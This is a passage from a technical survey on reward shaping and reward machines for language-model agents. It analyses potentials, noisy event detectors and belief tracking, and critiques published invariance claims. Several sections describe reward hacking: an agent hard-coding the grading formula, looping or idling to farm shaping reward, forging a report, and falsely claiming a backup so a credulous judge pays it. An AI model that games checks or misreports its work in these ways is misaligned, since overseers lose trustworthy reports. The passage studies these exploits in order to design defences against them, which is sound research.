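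On three example tasks, the average competition score rose faster with the printed messages than without them. One training run on an image task never produced a valid solution, and the researchers saw this more often without the messages. However, the messages don't prevent shortcuts that produce a working program. In a task to find the phrase that expresses a tweet's sentiment, one agent learned to code the grading formula into its program and search the test tweets for the best phrase, without training a model. Such a program gets the same competition score whether or not it prints "trained model".

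### Prerequisite gates and gaming probes

Hu and colleagues, whose reward keeps the terminal potential, take more precautions because a lasting false positive would go straight into the total. Their potential is a weighted sum over checkable parts of the workspace. Each part v has a score $c_v(s)$ between 0 and 1, a weight $w_v$ and a set of prerequisites. The credit for a part is the lowest score among that part and all its direct and indirect prerequisites:

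$$\tilde c_v(s) = \min_{u \in \{v\} \cup \text{pre}^*(v)} c_u(s), \qquad \Phi(s) = \sum_v w_v\,\tilde c_v(s).$$

Here $\text{pre}^*(v)$ contains the prerequisites of v, their prerequisites, and so on. Applied to the migration, with the four milestones in a chain and a weight of 0.25 each, the gate has these effects:

| Final workspace | Checks that pass | Φ without the gate | Φ with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
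| Forged totals report, no data loaded | backup, schema, totals | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Everything done except the backup | schema, data, totals | 0.75 | 0 |
| Backup of an empty database, everything else done | all four | 1 | 1 |

The gate removes credit for a false positive late in the chain if an earlier check correctly fails, but it doesn't protect against a false positive in the first check. If the backup check wrongly fails, the agent loses credit for everything after it. The gate also depends only on the current workspace, so enforcing the order still requires memory. Without it, an agent that writes its backup last jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step.

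Each environment also has to pass eight automatic tests before Hu and colleagues use it for training, three of which concern the potential:

- The untouched files and 14 attempts to game the scorer must all score exactly 0.
- Partly correct workspaces must score strictly between 0 and 1, and the score must rise steadily to 1 along a reference solution.
- The progress scorer, the final verifier and the reference solvers must not share any code, so that a bug in one doesn't carry over to the others.

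The agent's files contain none of the grading code. Further hidden tests include plausible but outdated outputs, which must fail, and rewritten answers with the same meaning as the originals, which must get the same grade.

The first test finds checks that are true at the start, and the gaming attempts look for lasting false positives. But 14 attempts are few compared with the thousands of rollouts in which an agent may find a new false positive. The scorers, verifiers and solvers may also share errors, even though their code is separate. Coding agents helped write all three, so the same misunderstanding of a task could appear in each, and the verifier and scorer both compare the workspace with the same generated solution. That solution gives the graders information that the agent lacks. In a comparison run, GPT-5.6 (sol) wrote each verifier from only the files visible to the agent, and training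 had to discard 88% of the sampled groups. This could happen if a verifier accepted nearly everything or nearly nothing, and the figure doesn't show which.

### Machines and labels written by models

A reward machine needs a transition table and a labelling function, and a foundation model can write either. Creus Castanyer and colleagues give GPT-4o a description and an image of the task, and it writes the machine and the Python functions that detect the events. A second model criticizes the result over several rounds, and a person can approve or correct it.

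Agents trained with these machines solved three hard key-and-door tasks on which every baseline made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, they consistently gathered wood, stone and iron and then mined a diamond, while the same algorithm without the machine made very little progress. These results show that the event code was good enough for those tasks, but not how often it mislabeled events, because an agent can learn a task despite an occasional wrong label. In a separate test on 1,000 tasks, larger models wrote correct machines more reliably, but another language model did the grading.

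Parac, Ardon and colleagues directly compared machines written by a language model with expert-written references. The model, Gemma-4-31B, first listed the events for a group of tasks and then wrote a machine for each task. They counted a machine as correct if it accepted the same shortest sequences of labels as the reference, up to length 15. The machine was correct in 114 of 120 runs, and in all 120 when experts supplied the events. The six failures were malformed machines, for example with two possible next states for the same label. A program can detect these faults before training.

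The model did this well only when it wrote a small machine for each independent part of a task and a program then combined them. When it had to write one machine for the whole task, it failed in all 30 runs on three robot tasks whose parts could be done in several orders. The number of machine states multiplies in such tasks, so keeping the parts separate helps a language model as well as a human designer.

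Detecting the events was harder. The same model looked at images and answered a question about each event, such as whether a drawer was open:

| Label | Share of frames where it is true | Accuracy | Share of positive reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is on a given colour or shape (average) | 6.3% | 99.6% | 94.5% |
| Agent has just picked up a given kind of object (average) | 1.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
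| Cube is in the drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| Drawer is open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 56.3% |
| Window is fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 42.8% |

These figures imply that the model reported the drawer as open in about a third of the frames where it was closed. For the window, always answering "not open" would have been correct 63.9% of the time, more often than the model was.

The first row shows why accuracy is a poor guide for rare events. The false-positive rate there is only about 0.4%, yet one positive report in 18 is wrong. Parac and colleagues give a stronger example with an agent looking for coffee in an office of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. Its sensor detects a coffee machine 99% of the time when there is one and correctly reports nothing 99% of the time when there isn't. A detection is nevertheless right with a probability of only

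$$\frac{0.99 \times 2/108}{0.99 \times 2/108 + 0.01 \times 106/108} \approx 0.65,$$

because the agent is so much more often in a cell without coffee. Most milestones are similarly rare among the steps of a long rollout.

Querying a large model at every step takes a lot of compute, so Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's answers and used the classifier during evaluation. In the grid world, it corrected nearly all of the large model's mistakes. On the robot images, it still misjudged the window 42% of the time. Training on many labels can average out scattered errors, but the classifier still reproduces systematic ones.

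### Tracking a probability for each machine state

Instead of trusting every label, the training code can keep a belief, which is a probability for each machine state. Let $b_t(u)$ be the probability that the machine is in u, and let $\tilde L$ be the label that the detector reports. Parac, Ardon and colleagues update the belief with

$$b_{t+1}(u') \propto \sum_u b_t(u) \sum_L P(L \mid u)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u, L) = u']\,P(\tilde L \mid L).$$

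$P(L \mid u)$ is the chance that the true label is L when the machine is in u, and $P(\tilde L \mid L)$ comes from the detector's measured error rates. The indicator selects the labels that move the machine from u to u′.

In the paper's example, an agent has to reach a red object. Every object has a colour and a shape, and the detector catches 90% of true labels and falsely reports 5% of the others. If it reports "red" but no shape, the belief that the agent hasn't reached a red object is still 94%. If it reports "red" and "circle" together, the belief that the agent has reached one is 84%. For a migration, a backup file and a matching entry in the database's log could support each other in the same way.

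A belief can also correct itself later. Suppose the belief in "backup taken" is 0.65 and the next check finds no backup. If the check misses a real backup 10% of the time and correctly reports a missing one 95% of the time, the belief falls to

$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.10}{0.65 \times 0.10 + 0.35 \times 0.95} \approx 0.16.$$

This calculation assumes that real backups last and ignores the chance of a new one during that step. In *RM-VLM*, the reward is the change in expected total machine reward under the belief. If a backup is worth 1, the agent first gains 0.65 and then loses 0.49. These rewards telescope, so later evidence can cancel most of the reward for a false event, as differencing does for a brief false positive.

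The correction works only because $P(L \mid u)$ differs between machine states. If every state made each label equally likely, no report could favour an earlier state over a later one, and the belief would move only along the machine's transitions. In a machine without backward transitions, small errors would then add up towards the accepting state. The results with random flips show the difference. "Literal" means that the machine treats every label as correct, and "flat" means a belief that uses the same label probabilities in every state:

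| Chance of a flip | Six objects: literal | Flat belief | Full belief | Avoiding triangles: literal | Flat belief | Full belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

The figures are success rates. On the six-object task, a flat belief gave a lower success rate than no belief. The full belief also needs reasonable estimates of the detector's errors. On the same task at a 5% flip rate, assuming twice the true rate reduced success from 0.52 to 0.

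With real labels from the vision model, success at opening a drawer and a window rose from 0.59 with literal tracking to 0.98 with the full belief, the same as with perfect labels. For closing and locking them, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.53, compared with 0.97 with perfect labels. Some of the improvement may come from additional states, such as "unlocked", in the machines used with the full belief. A different learning algorithm reached 0.92 on the closing task with the same label-based rewards, so the damage from wrong labels also depends on the learning algorithm. All these agents used machines written by experts, not the ones Gemma generated.

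Repeated errors are a harder problem. Parac and colleagues use a simpler belief, updated at each step as if the label were new evidence. If the office agent stays beside a possible coffee machine and the sensor repeats its reading, the belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although nothing has changed. If reward follows the belief, the agent can get more reward by standing still. A software agent could do the same by repeatedly listing a directory while a model relabels the same ambiguous file. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect in their experiments, but their agents moved through grids and among floating balls, where the situation changes often. For files, the training code could skip the update when the workspace hasn't changed.

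### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Parac and colleagues also learn the reward machine itself, so a designer needs to supply only the event detectors. Their method samples ten possible versions of what happened in each rollout with uncertain labels. A logic program then searches for a small machine that explains as many of these versions as possible, giving more weight to those that occur often. The machine may leave rare versions unexplained, since they are probably sensor errors.

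Parac and colleagues' method requires the agent to know for certain whether a rollout succeeded, failed for good or remained incomplete. If the belief at the end of a rollout often disagrees with this outcome, the method learns a new machine. The same comparison can reveal errors in a hand-written machine. If the machine accepts a rollout that a reliable final verifier rejects, at least one of its labels or transitions is probably wrong.

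The researchers tested six tasks in the office and in a world of moving balls, mostly with noise only in the sensor for the first event. When one detection in ten was false, the method solved all six and performed nearly as well as agents with perfect hand-written machines. When one in five was false, it had trouble only with visiting four locations in order. A method that learned machines from the labels without allowing for noise succeeded on five tasks with perfect sensors, but did much worse with noisy sensors.

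In one test with noise in all the sensors, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. The hand-written machine could go directly from the start to the accepting state if the coffee and office sensors fired together. That transition is correct with perfect sensors, but with noisy ones it shifted a little probability to the accepting state at each step, which could end the episode early. For the migration, a designer can likewise remove any transition that skips several milestones if the environment never completes them in one step.

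With one false detection in five, performance started to fall for sequences of four locations and dropped sharply at five, because fewer successful rollouts had error-free labels. The learned machine can also omit necessary events. If an agent can't reach the office without passing the coffee machine, reaching the office is enough to explain every success, so the method may leave out the coffee. This omission doesn't change which real rollouts succeed, but it leaves the machine with no intermediate step to reward.

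Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the event detector and the machine together from observations and rewards. Their agents generally outperformed recurrent networks on small navigation tasks, most clearly when the agent was penalized immediately for touching items it had to avoid. The experiments assumed the correct number of event types was known in advance. The method learns by predicting rewards that the environment already gives, so it can't create milestone rewards for a task with only a pass or fail result at the end.

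## What is guaranteed when the agent's state is a transcript

A language-model agent chooses its commands from the transcript, and a transcript only grows. If the agent drops a table and restores it, the workspace returns to an earlier state, but the transcript is two commands longer. No transcript occurs twice in a rollout, so the agent's state never loops, and the rule that a loop earns nothing never applies.

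### Any transcript reward is a potential difference

If the transcript counts as the state, every reward computed from it is Markov, because the current transcript contains all the earlier ones. Every such reward is also a potential difference. Let $h_t$ be the transcript after step t and $r_t$ the reward for that step. At γ = 1, define the potential as the reward paid so far:

$$\Phi(h_t) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t) = r_{t+1}.$$

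This is a valid potential because $h_t$ determines every earlier step and therefore every earlier reward. With a discount, the same construction works if

$$\Phi(h_t) = \gamma^{-t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\gamma^{k-1} r_k,$$

since then $\gamma\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t) = r_{t+1}$.

State checks depend on facts that may be missing from the transcript. For them, the state can be the training code's log, which adds the workspace after each step. The log also only grows, so the argument still holds. On the migration trace, it covers both of the rules that rewarded idling or breaking things:

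| Step | Action | Pay the current count | Φ | Pay when a check turns true | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Migrates the schema | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Drops a table | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Restores the table | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Loads the data | 3 | 9 | 1 | 4 |

Every transcript reward can therefore be written as γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), so showing that a reward has this form gives no information about which policies are best.

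Some papers still claim a guarantee because their bonus is written as differences in potential. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) adds a bonus for the quality of a model's reasoning. The potential is a quality score for the reasoning so far, and the bare question scores zero, so the differences add up to the finished response's score. The paper concludes that the optimal policies stay the same. This doesn't follow, because the finished response keeps its score, so the total bonus depends on which response the model gives. The same derivation would apply to a bonus for the response's length, which can also change the optimal policies.

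Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, train a second model on which of the agent's rollouts turned out better. An action's reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the second model gives the action and the probability the agent's previous version gave it. With ideal training, these rewards add up to the utility that determines which rollouts are preferred, plus a constant for each prompt. Liu and colleagues call this potential-based shaping that preserves the optimal policies. Maximizing the sum would maximize the utility, but only because the two differ by a constant for each prompt. Step rewards with a different sum would also have the form of potential-based shaping.

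Liu and colleagues' algorithm also gives each action only its own normalized step reward, plus a weight for the rollout's outcome, so it doesn't train on the sum of the step rewards. It can still work well. They report that goal completion on SOTOPIA, a set of role-played conversations, rose by up to 48% when the agent talked to GPT-4o.

### Two conditions that exclude something

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that the invariance theorem also holds for bounded potentials that depend on the history, under the usual conditions. If the terminal potential is zero, even the potentials in the table do not change the ranking of policies. An agent that drops and restores a database table a thousand times collects 1,000 in shaping reward and loses all of it on the last step.

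Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the guarantee for rollouts that never end. It requires the final term $\gamma^T\Phi(h_T)$ to approach zero as $T$ grows, which doesn't happen with the reward-so-far potential. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, that potential reaches about 15,000 after 500 steps, and multiplying it by $\gamma^T$ gives exactly the discounted reward the agent has collected.

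Okudo and Yamada's potential is a constant times the number of subgoals the agent has reached. A simpler potential, high only in the subgoal states, worked poorly in their tests, probably because the agent lost the reward again when it left each subgoal. With subgoals supplied by volunteers, the counting version learned faster than the alternatives in navigation and robot-arm tasks. But these tasks end, and the published algorithm doesn't set the count to zero when they do, so the tests used a first-achievement bonus that the paper's proof doesn't cover.

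**A potential that depends only on the workspace.** Suppose Φ(h) = φ(s), where s is the workspace at the end of h. If the workspace is the same after steps i and j, the rewards between them add up to

$$\varphi(s_j) - \varphi(s_i) = 0.$$

Repetition then adds no net reward, and undoing progress removes exactly the reward that the progress added. The rule that gives reward whenever a check turns true can't satisfy this condition, because the workspace is the same after steps 2 and 4 but the rule's potential has risen from 2 to 3.

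The two conditions guarantee different things at γ = 1:

| | Terminal potential zero | Terminal potential kept |
|---|---|---|
| Φ depends on the workspace | Same ranking of policies; every loop sums to zero | Partial credit can change the ranking; every loop sums to zero |
| Φ depends on the whole transcript or log | Same ranking of policies; a loop can earn reward until the last step removes it | No restriction |

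A potential over pairs of workspace and machine state, such as one that uses first-achievement flags, prevents an agent from gaining reward through loops that return both to where they were. A fixed range also limits how much an agent can earn by repetition in the bottom-right cell. If Φ stays between 0 and 1, repetition can earn at most 1 in total, although an agent may still reach that limit by repetition alone.

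### Progress the agent can't see

Suppose Φ depends on the workspace, but the agent sees only part of it. If the terminal potential is zero and γ = 1, the potential differences in each rollout still add up to −Φ(s₀), so shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. This is true whatever the agent observes, so shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, including those that read the full transcript, only the latest tool result, or nothing. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* uses the same argument for agents with a limited view.

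For a single action chosen from transcript h, the corresponding result is

$$Q_\Phi(h,a) = Q(h,a) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s)\mid h].$$

The shift is the same for every action because the workspace is already settled when the agent chooses.

Suppose a script silently truncates a table in one run out of five. Φ is 0.75 if the table is intact and 0.5 if it isn't, but both transcripts look the same. Every action's value shifts by the average, 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70. The actual returns shift by 0.75 or 0.5, so the critic now has to predict hidden progress as part of the return. If it reads only the transcript, it can't do better than predicting the average shift.

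Without a critic, the hidden information can help. If the agent passes 90% of the time with an intact table and 10% of the time with a truncated one, subtracting the true Φ gives a mean squared weight of 0.14. Subtracting the best single number for both cases, the average pass rate of 0.74, gives 0.19. The true Φ is still a valid baseline, since the agent's choice can't depend on a fact it doesn't know.

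### What a limited view does to learning

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* measured these effects in 160 training runs. An agent without memory had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the only opening in a line of wall or lava. It saw only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around it, while the potential was computed from the full map. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both were scaled to equal −1 at the start.

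The table shows the average success rate over the whole of training, with the number of runs out of ten that never learned in brackets:

| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |

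The shortest-path potential helped where the unshaped agent couldn't find the opening, although the gain with the larger view was barely significant (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit anywhere and slowed learning at the wall when the agent had the smaller view.

A third kind of reward gave a bonus for every move that reduced the straight-line distance and no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 runs with this reward learned either task. This reward is also a potential difference over histories, where Φ is the total progress bonus given so far and the terminal potential is kept. Stepping back and forth between two cells forever earned a discounted return of about 2.0, comparable to that of reaching the goal.

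The valid potentials also made episodes end in lava more often early in training. With the straight-line potential, stepping into lava halfway along the route earned about +0.5, while a step towards the goal earned at most +0.12. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping.

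The three failed runs at the wall got stuck in loops until the time limit. With a negative potential and γ = 0.99, each idle step earns a small reward, so the researchers added 1 to the potential to turn this reward into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the cause is unknown. The critic may have been unable to learn the shifted values from such a small view, or the software's rescaling of rewards may have been responsible. The experiments gave no evidence that a smaller view changes the benefit of shaping in general. These results may also overstate the difficulty for language models, because an agent that keeps its transcript can infer more hidden progress than an agent without memory.

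### What a reward machine still adds

A transcript records the order of events, so an order-dependent reward is Markov even without a reward machine. The machine still helps by compressing the record. The migration machine has only six states, including the two terminal ones, so a learner can pool experience from many rollouts for each state. Transcripts almost never repeat between rollouts, so a value learned for a single transcript would almost never be used again.

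A designer can also check the order rule by running short sequences of labels through the transition table and seeing which ones it accepts. It is much harder to test a model that processes 60,000 tokens and outputs whether the backup came first.

An agent can receive every event and still fail to keep track of the machine state, as many of Allchin's agents did. When trained directly on the correct state, a recurrent network given the whole sequence identified it perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. A network given only a window of recent events dropped to chance accuracy on the longer sequences. So did a plain transformer on a parity task, even though it received the whole sequence. These networks were small, but a larger network with the same window would have the same problem, because it couldn't recover events it no longer receives.

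### When the context is cut or summarized

Long rollouts can exceed the model's context, so developers drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. If the training code computes rewards from its full log, the ranking of policies still holds, but the best policy available to the agent may be worse than with the full transcript.

Suppose the agent must warn the shop's staff before taking the system offline, and the part of the transcript that would show the warning is gone. In half of these cases it has sent the warning. Going offline without one earns 0, and a duplicate warning costs 0.2:

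| Choice | Already warned | Not yet warned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go offline | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Send a warning, then go offline | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Choose with the machine state in the prompt | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Shaping can't recover the missing 0.1, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. A line in the prompt that gives the reward machine's state can recover it, but the labelling function then has to run whenever the agent does, including after training. The line also mustn't reveal results the agent isn't supposed to have, such as those of hidden tests.

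Summaries cause another problem if a model computes Φ from the visible context. Suppose the score is 0.75, and the summary leaves out the evidence for one milestone, so the score drops to 0.5. If the training code starts the next step from 0.5 without subtracting the drop from the reward, the agent can list the backup directory, raise the score back to 0.75 and earn 0.25. It can do this after every summary. The code should either treat the summary as a step with a reward of −0.25 or compute Φ from the full log.

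The same gap appears in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, where a language model scores progress towards the current subgoal g. The paper proves that even badly wrong scores leave the optimal policies unchanged. But its algorithm uses the old subgoal on both sides of each step, even when the subgoal changes at the end of that step. At γ = 1, the sum is

$$\Phi(s_T, g_{T-1}) - \Phi(s_0,g_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_t,g_{t-1}) - \Phi(s_t,g_t)\big].$$

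The bracket is zero unless the subgoal changes. If the agent finishes a subgoal with a score of 1 and the next one starts at 0, the agent keeps a bonus of 1, and setting the terminal potential to zero doesn't remove it. The planner also replaces a subgoal that takes too long, so an agent can raise a subgoal's score to 0.9, wait for a replacement scored at 0.2, and keep a bonus of 0.7 without finishing anything.

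Using the new subgoal in the arrival term, Φ(s′, g′), restores the cancellation. The designer would then need to count completed subgoals in Φ, or finishing one would earn a negative reward. In the paper's numerical test, potentials up to 20 times the task reward preserved the best policy, but each state had one fixed potential, so the test couldn't reveal the problem.

### A teacher's likelihood of the answer

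Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, compute a potential from the transcript of an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. A teacher model reads the transcript S after each turn, and the potential is the logarithm of the probability that it would now give one of the accepted answers:

$$\Phi(S) = \log \sum_m p_{\text{teacher}}(A_m \mid S).$$

Each turn earns a reward of α times the change in Φ. The teacher is a frozen copy of the agent, replaced about every 200 training updates.

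The proof of policy invariance assumes a terminal potential of zero. Subtracting a constant can achieve this only if all final transcripts have the same potential, not always, as the paper claims. Suppose two rollouts fail, and the teacher would find the answer with probability 0.8 after one and 0.1 after the other. Their potentials are −0.22 and −2.30, and subtracting −0.22 from both leaves 0 and −2.08. At α = 0.1, the first rollout still earns 0.21 more than the second. The paper's pseudocode doesn't set the last potential to zero either, so an implementation that follows it gives partial credit for useful evidence.

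This partial credit is limited because Φ can't rise above zero when there is one accepted answer. At α = 0.1, a question whose accepted answer starts at a probability of 0.01 can therefore yield at most 0.46. Within that limit, nothing rules out credit for repetition. An agent might raise Φ by retrieving the same passage twice or by listing several candidate answers, one of which happens to be right.

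Researchers disagree about whether the teacher should change during training. Zhang and colleagues recommend a fixed potential because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover one that changes with the policy. Müller and Kudenko keep revising their potential, relying on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem. If the terminal potential is zero, a teacher that stays fixed during each rollout shifts all returns from the same start by the same amount, so replacing it between batches changes the values a critic has to fit but not the ranking of those returns. If the terminal potential is kept, a new teacher can also reverse the ranking of two failed rollouts, as new weights can in CodeLift.

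Xie and colleagues tested the method on seven question-answering benchmarks using PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm with a critic. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 41.7% exact matches, compared with 37.3% for PPO on outcomes alone and 28.5% for GRPO. Scoring with the teacher added about 12% to the computation. The gain could come from the partial credit or from less noise, because Φ uses the correct answer, which the critic isn't given. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

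Changing the potential had large effects:

| Potential for the seven-billion-parameter model | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Copy of the agent as teacher | 41.7% |
| No potential | 37.3% |
| Reward only for new highs in Φ | 35.2% |
| Stronger Qwen3 model as teacher | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 model as teacher | 29.0% |

Rewarding only new highs, which is a first-achievement bonus for a continuous score, did worse than no shaping. Shaping with either of the outside teachers also did worse, although each teacher could answer at least as many questions as the agent. Xie and colleagues suggest that a teacher's score is useful only if the teacher behaves like the agent. A policy-invariance guarantee wouldn't have prevented these results, because it doesn't cover learning speed.

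### A critic trained on milestones

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* trains web agents with a method called MiRA. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes subgoals for each task and checks which ones a rollout has completed. A separate network, the potential critic, then learns to estimate progress P between 0 and 1 from the past actions, the current page and the goal. The agent receives a reward of α times the change in P.

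| | TIPS | MiRA |
|---|---|---|
| What the potential depends on | The transcript and the correct answer | Past actions, current page and goal |
| Changes during training | A new teacher about every 200 updates | Continued training on new rollouts |
| Dependence on the policy | The teacher is an earlier copy of the agent | The agent's rollouts are the training data |
| Terminal potential | Assumed to be zero, but not set to zero in the pseudocode | Kept |

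The MiRA paper acknowledges that its reward doesn't meet the classical conditions. It argues that the reward won't bias the agent, because the main critic learns only from final success. But the agent's updates use the shaped reward, and the main critic doesn't subtract the added potential. Each action's weight also includes the immediate change in P, so the agent again greedily prefers steps that raise the potential immediately.

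The training labels could also teach a critic that a longer list of actions means more progress, in which case idling would raise P. The labels come from successful rollouts and rise linearly between subgoals. If a rollout completes its second of three subgoals at step 4 and ends at step 9, step 7 gets a label of about 0.86, whatever the agent did there. The limit on P keeps the total gain from idling below α.

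On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model succeeded 43.0% of the time with MiRA and about 35% without the potential critic. The share of subgoals completed separated successes from failures fairly well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only 60% of successful rollouts had completed every subgoal, so a reward machine that required all of them would have rejected the other 40%.

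### Judges that read the agent's own claims

When a model computes the potential from a transcript, the agent writes part of the evidence for its own reward. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a Gemini agent that tracks its own subgoals. The agent has to review a to-do list, and it marks the review as done because its last reasoning step listed the items. No reward depends on this judgment in the paper's planning system, but in training, the same judgment would reward the agent just for writing that it had reviewed the list.

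Suppose a judge scores the database migration and believes whatever the agent reports. Each milestone is worth 0.25, and the agent's first backup is faulty:

| Event | Change in a workspace potential | Change in the judge's potential |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes a faulty backup and reports success | 0 | +0.25 |
| Agent tests the backup and finds the fault | 0 | −0.25 |
| Agent makes a working backup | +0.25 | +0.25 |

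A workspace potential whose check catches the fault rewards only the repair. Under the judge's potential, an agent that stops after the false report gets as much shaping reward as one that does all three steps, and testing the backup can only lower its score. Setting the terminal potential to zero removes the advantage from the total, but an algorithm that credits each step with only its own reward would still train the agent to make claims and avoid tests. Using a judge that raises its score only after seeing evidence would remove the penalty for testing.

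Showing the judge only commands and tool results helps, but an agent can still print a false message from a script. Basing the score on a known answer protects better against false claims, because asserting a wrong answer usually lowers the teacher's probability of the right one. When Xie and colleagues instead had a language model grade each search for correctness, efficiency and clarity, GRPO scored 28.2%, no better than the 28.5% it reached with outcome rewards alone.

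The outcome reward can have the same weakness. In the MiRA experiments, agents got stuck less often but stopped with a wrong answer more often. Such stops made up about 31% of the trained agent's results. The paper attributes this partly to the model that judged final success, which often accepted the right page without checking the answer. A terminal potential of zero preserves the ranking of policies under whatever outcome reward the designer uses, including one that accepts wrong answers.
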